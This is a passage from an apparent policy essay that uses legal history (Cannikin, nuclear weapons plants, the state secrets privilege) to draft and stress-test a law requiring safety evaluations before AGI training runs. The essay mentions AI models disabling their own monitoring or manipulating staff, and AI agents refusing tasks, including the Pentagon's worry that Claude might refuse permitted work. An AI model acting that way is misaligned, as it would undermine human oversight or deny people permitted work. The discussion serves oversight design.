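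The groups spent most of the next four months trying to see government documents. On August 30, Judge George Hart ruled against them without a written opinion and ended their requests. The D.C. Circuit revived the case on October 5. It held that Congress had not suspended NEPA by voting money for the test, and that the statement had to mention responsible scientists who disagreed with the commission. The government then argued that not even a judge could look at the documents, but it lost. Hart released some of them on November 1, five days before the test. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Cannikin and the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971), they showed that officials had been running a secret, more critical review alongside the public one.

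One document was a memo by Russell Train, the president's chief environmental adviser. The commission had said publicly that radioactive groundwater would most probably take a thousand years or more to reach the sea. According to Justice William Douglas's Supreme Court dissent, Train relied on the government's own geologists and thought the water could get there within ten years, at perhaps 100,000 times the permitted concentration.

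Three days before the test, the appeals court found "a substantial question" about whether it was legal, but refused to stop it. In the D.C. Circuit's *The Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, Inc. v. Seaborg* (1971), the judges said they didn't have time to properly review several hundred technical pages. They also gave weight to the government's warnings about national security, which they said they "obviously can not appraise". Workers had begun filling the shaft above the bomb in late October, which made it impractical to remove the bomb. The government said that stopping now would delay the interceptor by at least a year, waste at least $118 million and possibly damage arms talks with the Soviet Union.

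On Saturday, November 6, the Supreme Court heard the case in a special session and turned the groups down by four votes to three, with two seats vacant. The bomb went off that afternoon. The judges couldn't have known in 1971 how much harm the test or a delay would do. The test didn't set off a great earthquake or a tidal wave, and government monitoring has not found radioactive water leaking into the sea. Another year's delay would probably have done little harm either, because the Army closed its only Safeguard site in early 1976, after a few months of full operation.

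Filling the shaft during the lawsuit made it much more expensive for a court to intervene. An AI project could try something similar by starting a training run the night before a hearing. But engineers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can usually pause a run and resume it later. The project would lose a few weeks' use of some very expensive computers, and its lawyers would have to persuade a judge that this loss mattered more than the test.

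Hart had also ruled that President Nixon's personal approval made Cannikin a "presidential decision", which courts couldn't block. The appeals court didn't accept his reasoning, but in 1992 the Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, doesn't cover the president's own actions. A statute that lets only the president waive a safety test should therefore expressly allow a judge to review the waiver.

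### Weapons the Navy wouldn't confirm

In the late 1970s, the Navy built 48 earth-covered ammunition magazines at West Loch, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The magazines could hold nuclear weapons, and three air facilities were nearby. A peace group called Catholic Action of Hawaii sued in March 1978 because the Navy's environmental assessment had ignored the risk of a nuclear accident. The Navy's rules forbade it to confirm or deny that nuclear weapons were there.

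To get around the secrecy, an appeals court ordered the Navy to publish a hypothetical statement describing what might happen if the magazines held nuclear weapons, without saying whether they did. The Supreme Court rejected this as an invention of the judges in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the Navy still had to consider the environment in its decisions, and might have to write a secret statement for its own use. But NEPA applied only if the Navy was proposing to store nuclear weapons, and whether it was doing so was secret, so its compliance with the law was "beyond judicial scrutiny".

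Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but thought his colleagues had been too vague about the Navy's duties. He believed the Navy had to write the statement regardless of secrecy and publish any part that wasn't classified. All nine justices accepted that NEPA covers secret projects, but none gave the people of Oahu a way to enforce it. The next year, a federal judge in California applied the decision to another naval weapons site, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Laine v. Weinberger* (1982).

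A law requiring a safety test for training runs above a certain size would have the same weakness if the project classified the size of its runs. Someone would have to prove that a run was large enough to need the test before a judge would consider whether the project had skipped it.

### How waste law reached the weapons plants

Congress passed a hazardous waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, in 1976. It required federal sites to comply, but exempted activities under the Atomic Energy Act where the two laws were inconsistent. The Energy Department concluded that its weapons plants were completely exempt. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed, but the Justice Department maintained in the 1980s that one federal agency couldn't sue another, because both answer to the president.

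In May 1983, the Energy Department admitted that about two million pounds of mercury had escaped or gone missing from Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that made parts for hydrogen bombs. The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation and another environmental group sued that September. While the case was pending, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected the Energy Department's claim that the waste law didn't apply to its plants. *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984) concluded that the law generally did apply, except where a particular rule would reveal secret nuclear data or prevent the department from doing its work. The office's lawyers had heard from two agencies that disagreed, whereas John Yoo later wrote the office's surveillance opinions almost alone.

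On April 13, 1984, the judge in *LEAF v. Hodel* ruled that the waste law covered Y-12 and that the department had broken the Clean Water Act by discharging pollutants without a permit (Environmental Law Reporter's *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984)). The plant kept making weapon parts after the ruling.

At Rocky Flats, near Denver, contractors made the plutonium triggers for nuclear weapons. On June 6, 1989, about 70 FBI agents and EPA staff arrived with a search warrant for the Energy Department. The University of Colorado's *Then* (2014) calls this the first raid by two federal agencies on another. That September the contractor, Rockwell, went to court, arguing that it couldn't run the plant without breaking the waste law. The department replaced Rockwell, suspended nuclear work at the plant and never resumed weapons production there, according to its *Rocky Flats History*.

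Criminal law shut down a major weapons plant, which no civil suit had done, though the Cold War was ending and the country soon needed fewer weapon triggers. The sudden shutdown created a new hazard by leaving large amounts of plutonium at various stages of processing. Rockwell admitted breaking the law and paid an $18.5 million fine (News From The States). Prosecutors didn't charge any individuals (A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado).

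States still couldn't fine the department for past violations. Ohio had spent six years trying to penalize it for pollution at a uranium plant in Fernald, and in April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never clearly allowed such fines. Congress responded with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, signed on October 6. States can now sue federal sites over hazardous waste and collect fines (EPA, *Federal Facilities Compliance Act Table*). The act covers even a single violation, and prosecutors can charge an agency's officials with crimes, though not the agency itself (EPA). Congress didn't make the same change to the Clean Water Act.

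A fine would affect a crash program much less than it affects a site that will be there for decades and has to keep dealing with the state government. A project spending $100 billion a year, about the same share of today's economy as Apollo was of the economy in its time, would spend the equivalent of Rockwell's $18.5 million fine in less than two hours.

### The bill for cleaning up

The Energy Department estimates that it will need another $641 billion to $840 billion and about 75 years to clean up its 15 remaining sites, according to the GAO's *Does Nuclear Waste Cleanup Really have a 'Not in My Backyard' Problem?* (2026). The Treasury Department's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026) puts the Energy Department's environmental liability lower, at $538.6 billion as of September 2025, but this excludes the cost of cleaning up sites where no feasible method exists yet.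 Auditors couldn't find enough evidence to support parts of that estimate, including at Hanford and Savannah River, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). The whole federal government's environmental liability has more than tripled since 1997, when it was $212 billion (GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026)).

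The bill gives an idea of what it costs to put off safety work until after the emergency. It doesn't measure how often anyone broke the hazardous waste laws, because much of this waste is older than those laws.

Some of the cost may come from enforcement itself. Experts consulted for the GAO's *Nuclear Waste* said that some states use their power over hazardous waste to regulate the radioactive part of mixed waste too. They said this may exceed the states' authority and has added billions of dollars in costs. At Hanford, the Department of Energy and Washington State disagree about how to treat 54 million gallons of mixed waste in underground tanks. Giving states a role in AI safety could lead to similar disputes over which decisions are about testing the model and which are about defense.

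### Stopping, disclosing and paying

Private lawsuits have sometimes stopped weapons work. In January 1995, a judge halted construction of an X-ray machine for testing mock weapons at Los Alamos because the Energy Department hadn't finished an environmental study. Construction didn't resume for more than a year. In September 2024, another judge ruled that the department had violated NEPA in planning to make plutonium cores at two sites. In a settlement, the department agreed to do a new study and to keep nuclear material out of the unfinished Savannah River plant until the study was done. These plaintiffs sued years before the equipment was due to operate, so a judge could take months to decide. The soldiers and contract workers who stopped compulsory anthrax shots didn't have that much time, but they could show that the military was about to inject them.

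Forcing disclosure has been easier. The Cannikin plaintiffs lost, but without their lawsuit the public wouldn't have seen Train's memo before the test. They also established that an agency can't simply leave its scientific critics out of an environmental statement. That was some help to later opponents of other projects, but it came too late to affect the test.

Lawsuits for damages have been slow, and they often fail. People who lived near Rocky Flats sued its contractors in 1990 and settled for $375 million in 2016. The government had promised to cover the contractors' losses, so taxpayers paid. In 1984 a judge found the government liable for cancers among people downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada, but an appeals court reversed him because the law protects officials' policy choices from claims for damages. Congress started compensating the victims in 1990. James Stanley, the sergeant who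 unknowingly took LSD, lost in the Supreme Court in 1987 because members of the armed forces generally can't claim damages for injuries connected with their service. When a hazard might kill many people at once, the prospect of compensating some of them decades later gives a project little reason to be careful.

### Who has been harmed?

A federal judge can hear a case only if the person suing has standing. That person must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant is causing it, and that the court can do something about it. Congress can create new rights to sue, but the Supreme Court won't let it waive these requirements by declaring that anyone may sue.

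*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) shows how hard the conditions are to meet when a program is secret. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who often spoke to people abroad challenged the 2008 law that widened the NSA's surveillance powers. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that the challengers were only guessing that the NSA would target their contacts. Some had started flying overseas to meet their contacts in person, but the cost of the flights didn't count because people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they merely fear.

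The government had assured the justices that someone else could challenge the law, because prosecutors would notify any defendant they used the evidence against. Prosecutors hadn't been giving this notice, and began only later that year, after Justice Department officials noticed the discrepancy. By then, Edward Snowden had leaked an order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' phone records. The ACLU was a Verizon customer, so it could now prove an injury that had existed before the leak. That gave it standing to sue, and in 2015 it won the ruling against the bulk collection.

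Standing is even harder to show when the harm is only a risk. In 2006, the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting chemical, even though the risk to any one person was small. The EPA put each person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at about one in 129,000, and another party defending the rule put it at about one in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so on those figures two to four of them would probably develop the disease. Someone worried about an AI training run might believe the danger was far greater than one in 200,000, but there is no accepted way to calculate it. The government would call the estimate a guess, as it did in *Clapper*.

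### The accident report

Even a plaintiff with standing can be denied the evidence. In October 1948, an Air Force B-29 carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia. Nine men died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying that the report would reveal military secrets, and wouldn't show it even to the trial judge. The judge therefore treated negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000.

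In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court overturned the award by six votes to three and set out what is now called the state secrets privilege. The head of a department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. A judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose something that should stay secret. If the danger seems clear from the circumstances, the judge shouldn't insist on reading the document, even in private. None of the justices read the report, and the widows settled for about $170,000.

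The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and a daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. It didn't describe the secret equipment, but it showed that the Air Force had not installed heat shields that its own orders required to prevent engine fires. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the Air Force hadn't deceived the judges. The court reasoned that the original secrecy claim could have referred to details about how the B-29 worked, which might have been sensitive in 1950. Even if so, the report was the best evidence that the Air Force had ignored a safety rule, and the person who ran the Air Force had the power to withhold it.

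The privilege has since blocked a case under the hazardous waste law. In 1994, workers from a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, better known as Area 51, sued over illnesses they blamed on the burning of toxic waste in open pits. The EPA then inspected the base, but President Clinton used a clause in the waste law for matters of "paramount interest" to exempt the base from disclosing the results. In 1998, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case on state secrets grounds. Nira Schwartz, an engineer, sued after accusing the missile defense contractor TRW of exaggerating its test results, and her lawsuit also ended after the government invoked the privilege. A lawsuit over a false report about an AI safety test would be very similar to hers.

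### Whether judges should defer

Judges have good reasons to be cautious in security cases. They don't get daily intelligence briefings, and they can't easily tell whether a year's delay would lose an arms race. If they are wrong, voters can't remove them. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar near whales off California, though lower courts had found that the Navy had probably broken NEPA. Chief Justice John Roberts deferred to senior officers who said the limits would spoil realistic training against submarines.

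But officials also exaggerate, sometimes without knowing it. Erwin Griswold, who defended Cannikin in the Supreme Court, had argued there a few months earlier that newspapers would gravely damage national security by publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He lost, and in 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any sign of such damage. Judges are also used to handling secrets, since they read classified evidence in espionage trials and approve wiretaps in the surveillance court. They have also ruled against a president during a war, in *Hamdan*.

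Much of the disagreement depends on what a judge has to decide under the law. NEPA requires an agency to study a danger, but then lets it go ahead. A judge who finds the study inadequate then has to decide whether stopping the project would do more harm than good, which raises the security questions judges are least able to answer. A law that flatly prohibits something is easier to apply. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it would have wiped out the snail darter, a small fish, in violation of the Endangered Species Act. The justices said Congress had already weighed the costs. Congress exempted the dam the next year, in a public vote.

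Four years later, the Court let the Navy continue bombing practice off Puerto Rico while it applied for the permit that the Clean Water Act required. That law also contained a prohibition, but the justices thought it left judges free to choose a remedy. If Congress wants a judge to stop an untested training run, it should explicitly require the judge to do so. The judge would then need to find out only how large the run was and whether someone had signed the test results, without having to form an opinion about China.

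### Who could sue over a training run

| Who | What they could claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company ordered to skip a test | Lost business, or punishment for refusing | It may want the contract more than the test |
| An engineer fired for refusing to take part | Lost pay and reputation | Weak protection for contractors' staff; state secrets |
| A neighbor of the data center | Noise and air pollution | The project can fix the pollution and carry on training |
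| A state | A breach of the law, if Congress lets states enforce it | Getting the information; disputes over state power |
| A member of the public | A share of a very large risk | Standing |

In theory, a company is the strongest plaintiff. Anthropic persuaded a judge in California to block one of the Pentagon's designations within a month of its announcement, which might be fast enough to affect a training run of several months. But Anthropic was defending its own business, and a company that had already agreed to skip the test would have no reason to sue. An engineer would know more than anyone else on the list, but would usually have to lose their job before they had an injury to sue over, and by then the run might be over.

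A data center's neighbors have the most ordinary injuries to sue over. If the data center relied on gas turbines without a permit, a judge could order it to turn them off, and training would stop for lack of power. Stopping the training would be a lucky side effect, since the judge would have no reason to ask about the model. Other members of the public would probably have to wait for a leak before they could sue, as the ACLU did.

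States seem the most promising plaintiffs, provided Congress gives them the power it gave them over hazardous waste. They have lawyers, and the president can't fire an elected state attorney general. A state would also suffer directly if a dangerous model damaged its hospitals or water systems. To get past the secrecy that defeated Catholic Action, Congress could require the project to tell a few host-state officials with security clearances about each run above the legal limit before it starts. If a required test was missing, Congress could let those officials raise it with a federal judge in a closed hearing.

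A governor who opposed the president might use this power to obstruct a national project. Congress could limit that by letting the state argue only that the project had not done the required test, and by requiring the court to rule within days. The project could end the case at any time by producing the test results.

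## Draft a rule for an AGI project and test it against the record

A state that went to court over a missing safety test would need a law specifying which test the project had to run. No such law exists yet, but anyone drafting one could use safeguards that researchers have designed for an AGI project.

### A board with the power to refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has taken direct control of all AGI development. Drawing on interviews with experts, the paper recommends seven features:

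- reports to the leadership at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability
- rules for pausing the work
- a board whose approval the project needs
- internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe
- a group that tracks rivals and prepares for diplomatic crises
- research on how to verify international agreements
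- limits on how much of the research AI systems may take over

The pause rules would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run by contacting a designated colleague, much as workers at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. That colleague would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. More senior people would have to approve longer halts, and the board would make the final decision. The seven people who watched Louis Slotin's fatal experiment had no comparable authority to stop it.

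The project would also list in advance the model abilities that must stop the work, such as guiding an amateur through making and using a bioweapon. Even if none of these appeared, the project would need the board's approval before a training run, after the main phase of training, before staff used the model, and whenever the model got access to new systems. Each time, the technical team would have to argue from evidence that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

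Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the members be chosen much as those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board are, but that Congress give them the power to refuse a run. The proposal came nine months before *Trump v. Slaughter*, though, and the president could now probably fire them.

A single national project would at least have no domestic competitor that could pull ahead by testing less. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A government worried about China might want the same exception.

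### Private owners or nine governments

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving the work to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments around the world, including rivals, to buy shares in them. The US government would promise not to nationalize the companies, but it would still regulate them and could halt development of more advanced models until they met its standards.

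This model would help anyone writing a safety rule because it would separate the regulator from the developer. It might also allow well-funded plaintiffs to sue the developer. Bostrom thinks that if the company were a public benefit corporation, which has a legally defined public mission, foreign governments could sue it in American courts for neglecting that mission. But in the version with a single company, the government might subsidize the company, waive regulations for it and hold back its competitors. The government would then be both promoting and regulating the company, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power.

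Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with AGI. Nobody runs a military campaign by issuing regulations, and he expects AGI development to depend similarly on the judgment of the people in charge. This is a good argument against writing new rules in the middle of the project, but a weaker one against a test that Congress settled before the project began.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes spreading control among governments. His plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), has nine founding members, the United States and eight allies. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The examples of major decisions don't include starting a training run, so the United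 States could apparently approve one by itself.

MacAskill's physical safeguards are stronger than his voting rules. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, so that using it would require the consent of six of them. An American president could fire the members of an American board, but not foreign leaders such as the prime minister of Japan. MacAskill offers the plan tentatively and concedes that an international project could be more bureaucratic and fall behind its competitors.

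### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

In all these designs, the people doing the work might notice an unlawful order and refuse it. But AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, would probably do much of an AGI project's work, including starting and supervising training runs, so fewer people could refuse.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law themselves. An agent would refuse an illegal action even if the action served the interests of the people giving the orders. The idea comes from the ordinary law on employees and others who act on someone else's behalf, who must still obey the law themselves, as the critique *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies the idea to government. It calls for officials to verify, before giving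 an AI agent any government power, that it will obey the law even when instructed not to.

An AI agent's refusal to carry out an unlawful order has no close historical precedent. A strong link in a nuclear weapon can reject a wrong code, but it has no way to check whether the order was lawful. James Comey could judge lawfulness, and his refusal in 2004 worked because a wave of resignations would have embarrassed the president. If an AI agent's refusal stayed secret, it would embarrass nobody and would only delay the run until someone retrained the agent or started the run by hand.

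It's also unclear whose reading of the law the agent should follow. If it treated opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) as binding, as the rest of the executive branch does, it would have helped with STELLARWIND. If it interpreted the Constitution for itself, it would be using a power that no voter had given it. An AGI project could avoid much of this problem by giving the agent a narrower job, such as checking that the required signatures and test results are on file before a run starts.

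Even that job requires the agent to behave in use as it did in testing, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* questions whether the idea is technically feasible. The Pentagon might not accept such an agent either. In its dispute with Anthropic, it worried that Claude might refuse tasks the contract allowed. A law-following agent should refuse only illegal tasks, but a military buyer would have trouble confirming this in advance. The *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cautiously call law-following AI a "plausibly desirable" technology.

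### One sentence and six ways around it

Suppose a Senate lawyer starts with this rule:

> The project may not begin a training run that uses more than twice the computing power of its largest earlier run until its newest model has passed the safety evaluation.

The rule depends on computing power because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out, developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Doubling is a strict trigger. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety framework in 2025 called for new tests after a twofold increase, Anthropic's after a fourfold one and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. Those frameworks also counted gains from better algorithms.

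A five-member board runs the evaluation. It hires outside experts to make 1,000 attempts to get the model's help with a biological weapon, and the model passes only if none succeeds. The model then spends 30 days under supervision on an isolated network, and fails if it tries to disable its monitoring. These numbers are only examples. If none of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, a statistical rule of thumb would put the success rate of similar attempts below about 0.3 percent.

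**Rewriting.** In 2025 and early 2026, the Energy Department cut more than 750 pages from its reactor orders without telling the public. If the lawyer's sentence were an internal order, the project's director could change "passed" to "attempted" in an afternoon. The lawyer makes it a statute instead, and adds:

> Only Congress may change the number of attempts, the pass mark or the 30-day period. The board may make the questions stricter at once, but may not use easier ones until 60 days after sending them to the responsible committees.

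**Waiver.** Homeland security secretaries have issued more than fifty waivers for border barriers. The power to waive soldiers' consent to unapproved drugs is much narrower, so the lawyer copies that one:

> Only the president may waive the evaluation, in writing and for one named run, after the board has reported what the skipped tests might have found. A court may review the waiver, which ends with the run.

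In a sudden emergency, the president would be more likely to need a model that already existed than one that would take months to train. In the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests letting an auditor release one named version of a model early, but only to respond to a specific incident. A public body would then confirm or revoke the decision. Congress could add this exception without making it easier to start a new training run.

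**Secret opinion.** John Yoo's opinion on STELLARWIND left out the clause that limited wiretaps in wartime, and almost nobody could read it. The lawyer adds:

> This law applies to military and intelligence projects, in war and in peace. A later law can change this one only by naming it. Starting an untested run without a waiver is a crime. A legal opinion is no defense unless the head of OLC, a second OLC lawyer and the project's general counsel signed it, and the responsible committees had received the full text at least seven days before the run.

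A later Congress could still override the law without naming it, but judges would probably expect it to make that intention clear.

**Relabelling the run.** The Missile Defense Agency put interceptors in their silos before the required operational testing by never formally entering full-rate production. The lawyer's first sentence has a similar gap. If each run used 1.9 times the computing power of the last, three runs would bring the project to almost seven times its starting point without a single test. The project could also use an untested model to improve its algorithms, and so gain a great deal without a larger run. The lawyer therefore replaces the comparison with the "largest earlier run":

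> A training run is any computation that changes a model's weights, whatever its purpose and whoever pays for it. The limit is twice the total computation used for the last model that passed. Until a model passes, the project may use it only for testing.

A rule that counts everything that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would cover late adjustments as well as the main training. The words "whoever pays for it" would also cover private money, which could fund an AI project the way Saudi Arabia's payments funded the contras.

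**Replacing the evaluator.** The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lost its quorum in January 2025, and some department officials later used this as a reason to ignore its requests. The lawyer adds:

> A run above the limit may begin only after three Senate-confirmed members of the board have certified that the model passed its evaluation. A failed evaluation stands until the model passes a new one, even if the board's members change.

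If the president fired members who refused to sign, their replacements would face the same failed result and would have to certify a specific fact rather than their general confidence in the model.

**Hiding the result.** In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission withheld its own experts' warning about the Fermi reactor from the public. An AI project could also hide a bad result by testing one version of a model and using another. To prevent this, annawang would have developers file a hash with an auditor before testing. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and in practice any change to the weights produces a different one. The lawyer adds:

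> The project must file the model's hash with the board before the evaluation. At least 14 days before the run, it must give the full results to cleared staff of both parties and to cleared officials of the host state. If the results or certificates are missing and no waiver applies, a federal court must stop the run within seven days of the state's request.

But a hash doesn't reveal a model that the project never registered. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a possible remedy in which auditors send a coded query to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an unreported run. The auditors would learn only whether the chip was in use, so this check would reveal little to a spy.

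A president could still openly defy the law and order the run. None of these clauses would cut power to the data center, though one of MacAskill's kill switches could.

### Measured against a 24-month project

If people in the project got around the rule, a remedy might come too late. Suppose the project lasts 24 months and they start bypassing the rule on the first day.

| Practice | Months to correction | Months after the project's end |
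|---|---|---|
| Ukraine whistleblower complaint kept from Congress | Less than 1 | None |
| Secret aid to the contras | About 24 | None |
| Bulk Internet metadata | 29 | 5 |
| Bulk phone records | 55 | 31 |
| STELLARWIND wiretaps | 63 | 39 |
| Compulsory anthrax shots | About 72 | About 48 |
| Harsh interrogation | 77 | 53 |
| SRAM-A missiles on alert | 220 | 196 |
| Copied telegrams | Almost 360 | About 330 |

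The median is 63 months, more than two and a half times the length of the project. If the bypass began halfway through, only a correction as fast as the one for the whistleblower complaint would come before the project ended. Some of these entries are open to dispute, especially the SRAM-A and the phone records, and a list of famous scandals can't be used to estimate how long a typical correction takes.

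The lawyer's draft copies the short deadlines of the whistleblower law. It would also make a run wait until it had three certificates, whereas surveillance under STELLARWIND continued while officials argued about it.

### Would a test give a rival the lead?

If the rule worked, it would sometimes slow the project down. The usual objection is that China, or another close competitor, could then get AGI first.

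In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind this objection and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. People who want to race assume that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If so, a nuclear-armed rival would regard an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centers before the project finished.

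The same assumptions make losing control more dangerous. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that such a system would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and that the risk of losing control is in theory highest in that case. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people directing it would have enormous power at home.

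Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma, each would prefer that both held back and races only if it expects the other to. An agreement could therefore last if each side could verify that the other was obeying it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) focuses on the danger of war, and warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate.

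This is a strong argument against an all-out race, but it doesn't fully answer the objection to a domestic safety test. Even in a trust dilemma, a country that is sure its rival will race has a reason to race too. Leaders who were confident of controlling the system might also prefer winning to mutual restraint, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma again. The case for the test then depends on the size of the US lead and how much of it the test would use up.

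Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, puts the American lead over China at several months, but thinks it's larger than it looks because much of China's progress comes from following American work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect an American slowdown to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. Slowing down a secret government project with excellent security would have less of this effect, since China would already be getting less from it.

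### The price in weeks

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

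But delaying a training run by six weeks delays AI progress by much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep working in the meantime. If the lawyer's rule delayed four runs in two years by six weeks each, multiplying that estimate by four would give a total delay of eight to twelve days.

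The ban on using an untested model would cause more delay, because AI now does a growing share of AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. Research would continue during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland belongs to, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent.

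Linear interpolation between those figures gives a delay of about 68 days for the lawyer's 30-day wait, roughly a tenth of a 24-month project. That would use up much of a three-month lead but less than half of a six-month one. The real delay could be quite different, since these forecasts depend on guesses about how quickly AI will speed up its own development.

Westover's more basic objection to rules like this one is that the test might not catch a dangerous model. With no agreed way to show that a very capable model is safe, the people judging the evidence would be under great pressure to approve it. The project might then continue dangerously with official approval. Hastings-Woodhouse also thinks a complete safety case is currently impossible for models much more advanced than today's, but concludes that the project should pause until its researchers can make one.

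Westover prefers limits that don't depend on judging a particular model, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. A government that feared losing its lead would be much less likely to accept a year's delay than a ten-week one.

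The lawyer's draft already contains a fixed wait, which would apply even if the other tests were poor. Outsiders can easily check it, like the FDA's two months of follow-up for Covid vaccines. Lengthening it from 30 days to 60 would add about eight weeks, by Gould and Bostock's estimates. The extra month would give testers more time to find problems that take weeks to appear, though Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.
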